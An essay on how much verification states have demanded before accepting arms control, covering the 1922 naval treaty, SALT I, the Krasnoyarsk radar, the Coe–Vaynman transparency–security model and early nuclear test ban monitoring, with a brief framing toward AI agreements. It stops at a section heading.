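# How much verification states required before accepting arms control, and what that implies for AI agreements

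## What verification is for, and how to tell when there is enough

An arms control agreement is a promise between states to limit, reduce or give up some weapon or military activity. Verification means gathering evidence on whether each party is keeping the promise, and judging what that evidence shows. Governments have asked for very different amounts of it. In 1922 five naval powers limited their battleships without inspectors. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union left underground nuclear tests out of their test ban, partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. In 1987 the two governments agreed to station inspectors outside each other's missile plants. States that wanted to limit artificial intelligence would also have to decide how much verification to require, but they would be counting chips and computations instead of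 missiles.

A state's verification threshold is the minimum assurance it requires before entering an agreement. Identifying that threshold takes some care, because negotiators tend to describe it with adjectives and because the word "verification" covers two rather different activities.

### Evidence and judgement

Monitoring is only the collection of evidence, which comes before any judgment about whether a party is complying. States do most of it with national technical means, which are their own satellites, seismic stations and other sensors, run without the other side's help. They can add on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place to check compliance. A treaty may also let a party that suspects a violation demand a challenge inspection at a place of its choosing. The host may insist on managed access, which means agreed limits, such as shrouds over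 equipment, that protect unrelated secrets.

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a report for the US Congress, describes a process that starts with the treaty's text, which defines what counts as a violation. Monitoring then produces raw data, which analysts sort and compare across sources. Their analysis always leaves some uncertainty, and political leaders must decide whether it shows compliance. Woolf describes this decision as essentially political. If leaders conclude that the analysis does not show compliance, they must choose a response, which can be a diplomatic complaint, a change in their own forces or, at the extreme, withdrawal from the treaty.

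A government can judge a treaty verifiable even when monitoring is weak. When the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons came before the US Senate in 1992, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence warned that American intelligence would have less than high confidence in monitoring several of the limits, including the number of warheads on some missiles. Administration officials still judged the treaty as a whole "effectively verifiable", largely because they thought Russia had neither the ability nor the motive to cheat.

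Evidence can prove that a state has violated an agreement, but no amount of monitoring can prove that it is hiding nothing, as Krass (1985) explained in *Verification*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Suppose a state has 1,000 warehouses, one of them holds forbidden missiles, and inspectors open 100 at random. They have a 10 percent chance of finding the missiles. If five warehouses hold missiles, the chance of finding at least one of the five rises to about 41 percent. Even if inspectors open all 1,000, the state could still be hiding missiles in a tunnel it never declared.

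Some American critics of arms control used this limit to argue against treaties. One of them, Amrom Katz, put it as a theorem: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass replied that the sentence is a tautology and would be just as true of a state with nothing to hide. He also pointed out that the data may do little to settle such a dispute. In a statistical model he cited, a state shuttles missiles among a larger number of shelters and opens a random sample of the shelters to the other side's satellites. The same missile count can be consistent with both compliance and cheating.

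More sensitive monitoring produces more false alarms, events that look like violations but have innocent causes. Analysts can screen these out only by putting more effort into each one or by reacting to fewer signals, and reacting to fewer signals means missing more real cheating.

Verification can be useful even if it never delivers proof. It can deter cheating by making discovery likely enough to fear, and it can give the parties the confidence to stay in the agreement. That confidence has practical value because military planners assume worse about an adversary when they know less. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) includes lower worst-case estimates and lower defence spending among the benefits. In the conclusion of the SIPRI study, Krass warned that the two aims can conflict. Monitors who try to catch everything are overwhelmed by ambiguous cases and erode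 confidence, while a relaxed system tempts the parties to stretch the limits.

### Four quantities

A government that wants "good verification" must specify four things before an engineer can build it: the size of the violation it wants to catch, the probability of catching it, the time this may take, and the response it will still be able to make afterwards. The probability of finding a violation of a given size within a given time is called the detection probability.

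These quantities constrain one another. In the warehouse example, a violation five times as large was about four times as likely to be found. Longer violations are also easier to find. A system with a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation each month has a 72 percent chance of detecting it within a year, if the violation lasts that long. Whether a year is soon enough depends on breakout time, which is how long a state would need to go from compliance to having the forbidden capability. If one state can break out in six months and its rival needs a year to build a counter, the rival will be too late even if it detects the breakout on the first day.

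Krass examined a proposed verification standard for a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. Under the proposal, the treaty would have been adequately verifiable if monitors had a "reasonable probability" of detecting secret production greater than 10 percent of the US stockpile over ten years. This standard specified an amount and a period, but left the probability vague and omitted the response to a violation. It was also less strict than it sounds. Krass calculated that 1 percent of the stockpile a year came to 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium or 1 tonne of plutonium, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, a former US Secretary of Defense, remarked that a president who accepted that many secret bombs a year as adequate verification would quite likely be accused of it on the front page of the *New York Times*.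 Yet the bombs would have had little effect on a military balance that already involved tens of thousands of warheads, and a cheater would still have had to build delivery systems for them in secret.

The required probability of detection is no easier to settle. A state that wants assurance for itself may insist on a 90 percent chance of detecting a secret nuclear test, while a 30 percent chance might be enough to deter a potential cheater. Krass thought there was no objective way to choose between the two figures, because the choice depends on how hostile the parties are and what each would gain or lose.

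### "Adequate" and "effective"

American governments tried to use a formula to decide how much verification was enough. In *Letter From President Nixon*, written in July 1969 before the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, President Richard Nixon told his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, that he would accept limits on US forces only once he was sure of detecting Soviet failures to comply "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". He recognised that 100 percent assurance might not be possible, so he asked that the margin of uncertainty be "reasonable" and said he would judge this himself.

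The formula became the standard of adequate verification. Krass reported that under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty was adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed "a significant military risk" or affected the strategic balance, and would do so "in time for the United States to respond effectively". Of the four quantities, this wording gives the size: a militarily significant violation, meaning one large enough to change the balance of power if it went unanswered. It ties the time to the response but gives no probability, although Woolf's account of the standard mentions "high confidence".

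Brown defended the standard before the Senate by describing what he called a double bind. He argued that any cheating large enough to matter militarily would be detected in time, so a state could hide only violations too small to matter, which would hardly be worth the political risk. When a senator objected to the word "adequate" by asking how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband told her he had been "adequately faithful", Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative.

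The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification in the 1980s. The House of Representatives had suggested "effective" in 1977, when Congress amended the law on the US arms control agency, but the Senate preferred "adequate" as the less ambiguous word. Eugene Rostow, the agency's first director under Reagan, said negotiators would no longer confine themselves to limits that satellites could check. They would first choose the limits that mattered strategically and then devise whatever measures were needed to verify them. Those measures would have to catch real threats in time and also "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". In practice this meant more on-site inspection. Dewey (1987) singled out that feature when he called the new test more stringent in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

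The new word reflected a different view of small violations. Reagan's officials believed that the Soviet Union had broken treaty provisions even where it gained nothing militarily, and that ignoring such violations would hurt the United States politically. They therefore wanted to detect violations that called for only a political response. But they returned to the older test when defending their own treaty. Paul Nitze, a Reagan adviser and negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not field a militarily meaningful force without the United States getting some indication of it. Woolf concluded that the two standards were quite similar in practice. In 1985, Krass had already called the difference little more than semantic and symbolic.

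Krass argued that a verification system can keep working only if its standard is the timely detection of militarily significant violations. He judged the alternatives by what they would demand of the people running the system. One school of American opinion treated a treaty like a commercial contract, in which every breach counts. Monitors would then have to watch everything closely, which causes more false alarms, and governments would have to argue over each ambiguous case. Between parties that already distrust each other, an accusation does lasting damage even if an innocent explanation turns up. A more suspicious school wanted the Soviet Union to prove that it was hiding nothing, which no state can do. A standard of military significance is less demanding and leaves room for the disputes that any treaty produces. But Krass did not expect any verification system to be immune to politics.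 Three administrations had given the SALT agreements excellent compliance reports, a fourth had rejected them on the same evidence, and he found it very hard to imagine a system that could withstand such a shift.

The first of two serious objections is Dewey's argument that the assumptions behind the adequate standard had failed in practice. The Soviet Union had built a missile-tracking radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American intelligence had missed it for about 18 months, no firm response had followed its detection, and the commission that handled complaints had achieved almost nothing. Much of this is fair, but it bears on the response more than on the monitoring. A government that will not act on a photograph of a radar is unlikely to act on an inspector's report about it, so the failure gives little reason to prefer "effective" over "adequate".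 In a Deep Cuts working paper, Edward Ifft judged that the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification regimes generally, and his examples (North Korea, Iraq and Iran) came from a later period with far more inspection.

The other objection is that "militarily significant" has no fixed meaning. People who thought nuclear weapons served only to deter nuclear attack could tolerate large shifts in numbers, because a state able to retaliate stays safe. Those who thought even a marginal lead brought political influence could tolerate very little change. Krass recognised this and counted it in favour of his standard, since it would move the argument from verification to military doctrine, where he thought it belonged. Even if he was right about that, the standard cannot by itself set a numerical threshold.

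### What each side can afford: the Coe–Vaynman model

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rivals seldom disarm together, even though equal reductions could preserve the balance between them and save money. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often avoid agreements because inspections that prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. They call this problem the transparency–security trade-off.

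Their model has two states. One might arm, and the other monitors it. Time runs in short periods. In each period the monitoring state either proposes a settlement of whatever the two are disputing or takes some costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If the arming state accepts the proposal, it then decides whether to invest in arms secretly. Six quantities matter:

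- λ is the chance that an investment in arms succeeds within one period.
- τ is the detection probability, here the chance that the monitoring state learns of an investment by the next period.
- k is what one period of investment costs the arming state.
- G is the gain from cheating: how much better off the arming state would be with its new weapons than if the other side caught and punished it.
- S is the surplus from a deal, the value that the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war.
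- δ is the discount factor, the weight of next period's payoffs relative to this period's.

(G is shorthand here for a difference between two payoffs in the original.) Consider first a deal without inspection, in which the monitoring state relies on its own satellites and spies. The arming state will keep the deal if cheating costs it at least as much as it expects to gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

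The right-hand side is the temptation. With probability λ the arming state gets the gain G, one period later, and it pays k for the attempt. The left-hand side is what it puts at risk. The most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance is the surplus S, and it can withdraw the reward in two events: the arming succeeds and everybody sees the new weapons (probability λ), or the arming fails and monitoring catches it (probability τ(1 − λ)). Solving for τ gives the least monitoring that will support the deal:

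τ ≥ [λ(G/S − 1) − k/(δS)] / (1 − λ)

Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, the arming cost is 0.02, the surplus is 1, the gain from cheating is 2 and the chance of success is 0.1 per period. The numerator is then 0.1 × (2 − 1) − 0.02/0.95, or about 0.079, and dividing by 0.9 gives a required τ of only about 9 percent per period. A state that kept cheating would get its weapons before anyone caught it about 56 percent of the time. The threat of detection still deters it, because it loses the surplus whether its programme is detected first or succeeds. This supports the idea that a 30 percent chance of detection might be plenty in some cases.

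The requirement rises quickly when arming gets easier. At λ = 0.3, all else equal, the monitoring state needs about 40 percent per period. Doubling the gain also raises the requirement, to about 31 percent with G = 4 and λ back at 0.1. Coe and Vaynman illustrate the gain with nuclear weapons, where a limit of a hundred needs less monitoring than a ban because a few hidden bombs change the balance much more when the other side has none. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had argued in 1961 that inspection must grow as arsenals shrink, for much the same reason. Krass disputed this using the historical record, in which both arsenals grew between 1961 and 1985 and so did the demands for verification. I think the two claims are compatible only because Wiesner held the level of distrust constant, whereas in those decades distrust and arsenals rose together.

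These examples hold the surplus at 1 for illustration, but in the full model it changes with the other values. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that if the monitoring state would tolerate the arming without a deal, the two sides lose only the expected cost of the arming, k/[1 − δ(1 − λ)]. That cost rises with k and falls with λ, because a programme that succeeds sooner costs less in total. The percentages therefore show how the requirement responds to one change at a time and are not estimates for any real treaty.

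If the monitoring state's own sensors fall short of the required τ, the arming state can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only about compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. They reason that a state that detects cheating immediately is no worse off than it would have been without a deal, and until then both sides have saved the cost of an arms race.

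Real inspectors learn other things too. They may see how well a base is guarded, recruit informants or collect targets for an air strike, and all of this improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict. At some point it would rather use the information than keep the deal. Openness therefore has a ceiling as well as a floor. The ceiling comes from a second condition: the deal must be worth enough to stop the monitoring state from exploiting what it has learned, and also to stop the arming state from expelling the inspectors and arming in the open. With the symbols above, and with R for the amount by which the monitoring state's value from a conflict under inspection exceeds its value without any deal, the condition becomes

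R ≤ S − λG + k/δ

The surplus must be large enough to offset both states' temptations. The amount needed to keep the arming state from shutting out inspectors, λG − k/δ, is not available to restrain the monitoring state. The table applies both conditions to the same numbers.

| Chance that arming succeeds (λ) | Gain from cheating (G) | Least detection probability per period, without inspection | Highest tolerable R |
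|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 40% | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 4 | no level is enough | none |

As cheating becomes more attractive, the monitoring state needs to see more and the arming state can safely show less. The last row is a case of fast breakout, in which the weapons arrive so quickly that even certain detection one period later does not deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming periods short enough to keep λ and k small, in effect assuming that the monitoring state can react quickly. Their result that enough openness always permits a deal depends on that assumption.

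How steeply R rises with openness depends on the weapon and the country. Plants that make fissile material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without needing access to much else. Turning the material into bombs is quick, takes little space and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to enter all of them to verify a ban. Inspections reveal little that rivals don't already know about a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants, but a great deal about a closed state whose army both runs the plants and protects the regime.

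The model leaves out some of what troubled Krass most. It assumes that monitoring produces no false alarms, that each state acts as a single decision-maker, and that the only unknown is whether the arming state has invested. Krass attributed much of the difficulty to conflict within governments, where senators distrust their own intelligence agencies and officials leak against each other. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic quarrels over verification are bitter only because the trade-off is usually severe. If inspection were harmless, they argue, each side could accept enough of it to satisfy the other side's hawks. SALT fits that answer badly, since opinion in Washington turned against the agreements while the evidence stayed the same. The model is also hard to test directly. Nobody has measured λ or τ for a historical treaty, so Coe and Vaynman rely on what policymakers wrote and said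 about their ability to detect cheating and the dangers of letting inspectors in.

The model does make predictions that such records can contradict. Where a state's own sensors already reach the required τ, it predicts a deal without inspectors. Where they do not, it predicts a deal if the necessary inspection exposes little else, and no deal otherwise. Warships are the natural candidates for a deal without inspectors because they are large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything civilian.

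## Naval limits in 1922 and missile limits in 1972, agreed without inspectors

On 6 February 1922, in Washington, the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty limiting their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of each fleet. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and long-range missile launchers in the two SALT I agreements. None of these agreements provided for inspectors, and each government relied on its own spies, attachés or satellites to check whether the others were complying. Similar proposals failed in both periods. Governments could not agree on limits for armies and air forces between the wars, and a proposed freeze on nuclear missiles and bombers failed in 1964.

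### Counting battleships from outside

The Washington treaty was easy to check because its text (FCDO, 1924) named the individual capital ships each power could keep. With a few exceptions, the United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, including unfinished ones, and new capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, and the three accepted a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. To check compliance, a foreign navy only had to find out whether the condemned ships were gone and whether anyone was building new ones.

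Governments were confident that they could detect warship construction without inspectors. Shipyards usually built battleships in the open, and the work took years, so a rival would still have time to respond after discovering one. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1921 paper in which the Admiralty, Britain's naval ministry, predicted that "it would not be long before the Admiralty heard" of a battleship or submarine under construction. At the Washington conference, the French said it was difficult to lay a keel without the world knowing. In 1932 the Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" to establish how many ships a navy had or how large their guns were.

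California State College at Los Angeles Foundation's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the US arms control agency, found no sign that the negotiators of any of the naval treaties had considered a control body. The navies apparently planned to rely on their attachés, the officers posted to embassies abroad, who rarely complained that they lacked the information to judge compliance. The navies did this without strong intelligence services. CIMSEC, a maritime security group, says American naval intelligence after the First World War gathered so many press clippings that piles of information went unused.

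Weight was harder to check than numbers. The treaty measured ships by "standard displacement", which Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, explains as the weight of a ship fully manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve boiler water. No ship was ever in that condition, so even an attaché who could see the harbour clearly could not have measured it directly. The Admiralty knew that small excesses would escape notice, but it regarded them as marginal and believed that a "large excess would be readily detected". Extra weight might allow a ship thicker armour, but it would not increase the number of battleships in a navy.

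The powers later extended the limits and began to exchange more information. In the London treaty of 1930 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on the reference site NavWeaps), they agreed to lay down no replacement battleships before 1937. The treaty also limited smaller warships, so limits now covered more than 70 percent of the American, British and Japanese fleets. Under a second London treaty, in 1936, each party sent the others its annual building programme, and the details of every new ship at least four months before laying its keel. Britain and Germany had agreed on a similar exchange in 1935, when they limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one. The Admiralty had wanted that agreement partly because it would provide firm information about German shipbuilding, so monitoring was one of the benefits of the deal, whereas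 governments usually treat it as a condition for making one.

### Armies, aircraft and empty stores

Armies and air forces were harder to count because much of a country's military strength could remain in civilian life until it was needed. A state with conscription could call up trained men quickly. British officials noted in 1921 that conscription would also give the French air force as many skilled mechanics as it wanted in an emergency. Aircraft factories could switch from commercial to military production, and some civilian aircraft could serve as bombers. An observer who counted every soldier in barracks and every military aircraft would still not know the size of the force after mobilisation. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft for this reason.

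Governments could in principle have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have slowed mobilisation and made violations easier to see. Coe and Vaynman mention this option but note that the loss to the civilian economy might have been too great.

Governments had better reason to think that inspection would work. After the First World War, Allied commissions had inspected Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. The California State College at Los Angeles Foundation judged that the commissions' reports and the attachés' estimates had measured German violations with remarkable accuracy. But the commissions could not make Germany correct the violations. They complained first to the German government and then to a conference of Allied ambassadors, whose last resort was to recommend occupying Germany's border provinces. Britain in particular often thought this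 penalty too drastic for the offence, and the Allies increasingly ignored it. France still insisted on similar inspections in any wider agreement on land or air forces.

Britain would not accept inspectors on its own territory. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised under the Locarno treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that French inspectors would discover how little the promise was worth.

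Coe and Vaynman treat this as a case of the transparency–security trade-off, and it fits, though less neatly than they suggest. In their model, the damage comes from an adversary that exploits what inspectors learn, while ministers here worried that a friend would lose confidence in them. American officials had the more usual fear that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

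Ships and armies differed in more than verification. A naval race was very expensive, and the 1968 study concluded that economic self-interest had mattered at least as much as the desire for peace in producing naval limits. Britain had exhausted itself in the war, Japan lacked the resources to compete, and American voters did not want to pay. France had Germany on its border and would have been reluctant to limit its army under any inspection scheme. Coe and Vaynman searched conference transcripts and internal British and American papers and found little evidence that governments chose to limit battleships because they saw them as offensive weapons. Historians of the later negotiations report that each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

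### From the freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. It asked for extensive on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union refused. A freeze would also have locked in an American lead in numbers, which gave the Soviet Union another reason to refuse.

U.S. officials had not worked out how to verify their own proposed freeze. The State Department's *Summary of Actions* from a meeting of senior officials in June 1964 lists the questions they had not settled: what controls to put on launchers, how far to restrict research and prototype testing, which missile defences to include, and whether inspectors making spot checks would also need aerial surveillance. They were also concerned that explaining how they would verify the freeze might compromise intelligence sources.

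According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials eventually decided that inspections of the relevant factories would not be in the US interest, because inspectors might learn about warheads and the devices that help them get past defences. But the officials also thought they could not judge Soviet compliance without those inspections. One official later said the Americans found inspection of their arsenals no more acceptable than the Russians did. The Soviet objection to inspection was not absolute, since at one stage the Soviet Union proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them.

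SALT I resembled the freeze, and a later National Academies account of freeze proposals described it as a partial one. Its interim agreement limited the launchers of long-range missiles, in silos on land and on submarines. Its Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two missile-defence sites with 200 interceptors in all. The parties cut this to one site and 100 interceptors in 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002). The United States dropped its demand for inspection because it now believed satellites would be enough.

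The negotiators also changed what they counted. The freeze would have limited missiles, which satellites cannot see inside a silo or a factory. SALT I instead limited silos and submarines, because silos stay in place and American satellites could photograph them reliably. It left out warheads because satellites could not count them. One missile can carry several under its nose, and Dewey noted that nobody could verify the number without the inspections that Moscow refused.

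Verification may also have been a convenient excuse for not limiting warheads. *The politics of verification*, a chapter of Krass's 1985 SIPRI study, cites the memoir of Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator. Nixon had told Smith to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept this demand. The Americans probably would not have welcomed such inspections in their own country either. When a senator raised the prospect of communists in American defence plants, William Colby, a former head of the CIA, replied that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not much like to see Soviet colonels in its secret workshops.

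Coe and Vaynman attribute the change between 1964 and 1972 to the launch of American spy satellites, but this is too simple, because the United States was already photographing the Soviet Union from space before it proposed the freeze. Better satellites made it more confident in what it saw, and it then chose limits it could check from the photographs. The Soviet Union had also built many more missiles by 1972, so it no longer had to accept a large disadvantage. The two episodes are therefore a fairly weak test of how much monitoring mattered by itself.

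### Protecting the satellites

A government that relies on satellites needs some assurance that the other side will not blind them or hide weapons from them. SALT I therefore barred each party from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification and from using deliberate concealment that impeded verification. These rules required little openness from either side, but each had to leave its silos visible.

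The treaties never defined "national technical means". Krass explains in *Technology and politics*, another chapter of the same SIPRI study, that the United States did not want to reveal its more sensitive methods, and that any method missing from a list might have lost its protection. American participants also said that the Soviet Union was unwilling to recognise US listening posts in third countries, and that the United States would not accept a definition that excluded them. The vague term let both sides adopt new technology without renegotiating, but it also left them free to disagree about which methods the rules protected.

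Satellite photography had become acceptable without any formal agreement. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and at first objected just as strongly to satellites, but it dropped the objection in 1963 and never explained why. Krass thought the most likely reason was that Soviet leaders had realised how useful their own satellites would be. From 1961 until President Carter spoke of it in 1978, no American administration publicly admitted photographing the Soviet Union from space, and this silence may also have helped.

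The parties had more trouble with telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends to the ground during a test flight. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt its signals, after its spies had learned how well American satellites could monitor them. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified, allowed encryption except where it impeded verification of the treaty. But the same signals could show the weight a missile carried, which the treaty limited, and help analysts estimate its accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. In 1984 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule. Krass suggested that satellite photography had won acceptance partly because it was difficult to stop. A state would have to attack a satellite to interfere with its camera, whereas it can easily encrypt a radio signal.

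### Violations, and how long they took to surface

The naval treaties kept a good reputation for decades, but figures for individual ships show violations. The 1968 study concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the treaties, and found no support for the charge at the Nuremberg trials that Germany had built capital ships above the agreed displacement. However, NavWeaps gives the German battleship *Bismarck* a standard displacement of 41,673 tons, 19 percent over the 35,000-ton limit. Naval Gazing describes cheating under the Washington treaty as extensive, and considers Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers probably the worst violations on tonnage.

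Monitoring from outside also left a false suspicion in place. The Washington treaty barred new fortifications on Japan's Pacific islands, but Japan let no foreign naval observers visit them. American officers who had once scorned inspection came to want it, because they believed that Japan was secretly fortifying the islands. This suspicion helped to persuade American officials that Japan would not keep its treaty commitments. The 1968 study later found that Japanese records did not support it.

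The clearest violation of the 1972 agreements was the Krasnoyarsk radar in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outward, because a radar deep inside could help direct a nationwide missile defence. According to Dewey, the Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inward across more than 2,200 miles of Soviet territory. An American satellite first detected it in July 1983. Builders had already been at work for several years by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

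Dewey's estimate that the radar went unnoticed for about 18 months now looks too low. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) that construction had begun a decade earlier, which makes the delay about four years. Dewey may still be right that American intelligence missed the radar because it concentrated on places where it expected to find something, such as known test sites, and had no reason to look where the radar was being built.

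After 1983 nobody disputed that the radar existed, but the Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. A secret American report obtained by The Washington Times (*Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*) concluded that the radar could not track space launches and that it filled the last gap in Soviet coverage against incoming missiles. A Soviet paper (*On the Krasnoyarsk Radar*, George Washington University) countered that new American radars in Greenland and Britain breached the same article. Privately, Soviet officials knew that the American complaint was justified. Vitaly Katayev wrote in a December 1986 note, released by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty.

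The Soviet Union halted construction of the radar in October 1987. In July 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. It still denied any violation. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October 1989, six years and three months after the satellite had found the radar and about a decade after work began. Dismantling started in May 1990.

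### Were the thresholds high enough?

Judged by its own prediction that it would notice a large excess, the Admiralty required too little verification of tonnage. An American government study still treated the *Bismarck*'s extra weight as unproven a generation after the ship sank. One overweight battleship mattered little, but if Germany had overbuilt its whole fleet by the same proportion, its permitted 35 percent of British tonnage would have been about 42 percent, which the Admiralty would hardly have called marginal.

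Still, the naval treaties collapsed because Japan left openly, not because of hidden tonnage. It left after the United States and Britain refused its demand for an equal fleet at the London conference of 1935–36. The United States had little to threaten Japan with, because it had not built its fleet up to the treaty limits and public opinion made rearmament difficult. Inspectors in Japanese shipyards could have reported the cruisers' excess weight, but their reports would not have given the United States a way to respond to Japan's departure.

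American monitoring of the ABM Treaty met the standard of adequate verification, despite the four-year delay. Analysts expected the Krasnoyarsk radar to begin operating in 1987, four years after its discovery. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* pointed out that a missile defence would also need interceptors and smaller radars, which the Soviet Union could add later. Large radars take longest to build, so restricting where they could stand gave the United States early warning and time to respond, even if it could not agree on how. In 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed declaring a "material breach" of the treaty because they feared the unsettled atmosphere that would follow.

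The penalty that seems to have worked was withholding a future agreement. The United States demanded that the radar come down before it would conclude a treaty on strategic weapons, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) described the dismantling as an attempt to clear the way for that treaty. The penalty took years to work and depended on Soviet leaders wanting the next agreement.

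Both agreements met governments' verification requirements partly by limiting things they could already see. After 1922 the naval competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines, but poor monitoring cannot be the whole reason, since the Admiralty thought it would hear about new submarines too. The drawback was more direct in SALT I, which counted launchers and so let either side put more warheads on its missiles without breaking the agreement or hiding anything. Satellites could not have verified a limit on warheads, but Nixon's instructions to Smith suggest that Washington might not have wanted one even if they could have.

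## Nuclear test bans and the dispute over three or seven inspections a year

An underground nuclear test is over in less than a second, so an observer who misses it can't look again, as they could with a missile silo or a battleship that takes years to build. If the test is deep enough to trap its radioactive debris, the only sign of it abroad may be a tremor that looks like a small earthquake. Governments that wanted to ban tests therefore had to decide how small a hidden explosion their monitors must be able to detect. American and Soviet scientists first tried to agree on a figure in 1958, and governments were still arguing about it in 2026.

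### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Tests in the air or the sea are fairly easy to detect because they send out sound waves and spread debris. For a deep underground test, monitors depend on seismic waves. The fastest of these, the P-wave, travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. Analysts can estimate where the wave started from its arrival times at several stations, but they must then work out what caused it.

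In 1958 the experts accepted only the "first motion" method for telling explosions from earthquakes, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should move up first, whereas an earthquake should make it move down first at some stations. The method worked badly because P-waves often emerge gradually from background noise, which hides the direction of the first movement. A weak event stayed ambiguous unless analysts could rule out a test on other grounds, for example because the source was deeper than anyone could drill.

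Seismologists found a better way to tell earthquakes from explosions in the early 1960s, too late to influence the negotiations. Both also produce surface waves, which travel along the ground. In 1963, James Brune and his colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from explosions that otherwise looked the same size. Later work showed that analysts could identify 90 percent of all events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes because they were deep or out at sea, and could classify the rest by comparing the two kinds of wave.

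### The 1958 control system

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958. President Eisenhower's government thought the scientists were there to find out whether a test ban could be checked, while the Soviet government thought they were there to work out how to check a ban that would follow. The scientists had seismic records from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT).

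The number of control posts needed depended on the smallest explosion the delegations wanted to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, if five posts had to record a clear first motion. The Soviet delegation rejected that number. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference adopted a system based on his plan, so the delegations reached agreement largely by accepting that smaller tests might go unidentified.

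*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, by Herbert Scoville of the CIA, describes the bargaining from the American side. The Soviet delegation proposed 130 stations for a five-kiloton system but accepted the Western figure just before the conference ended. Each station might need about 30 specialists as well as support staff, and there might be as many as 100 requests a year to inspect places where the instruments had recorded an unidentified event. Inspectors would look for recent shafts and excavations, and might have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. Scoville thought that inspecting the unidentified events above five kilotons, plus a random selection of smaller ones, would keep a cheater from feeling safe.

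The conference did not settle who would order an inspection. The Western delegations wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet delegation wanted a commission to decide each case, and wanted every member to have a veto.

### How the agreement came apart

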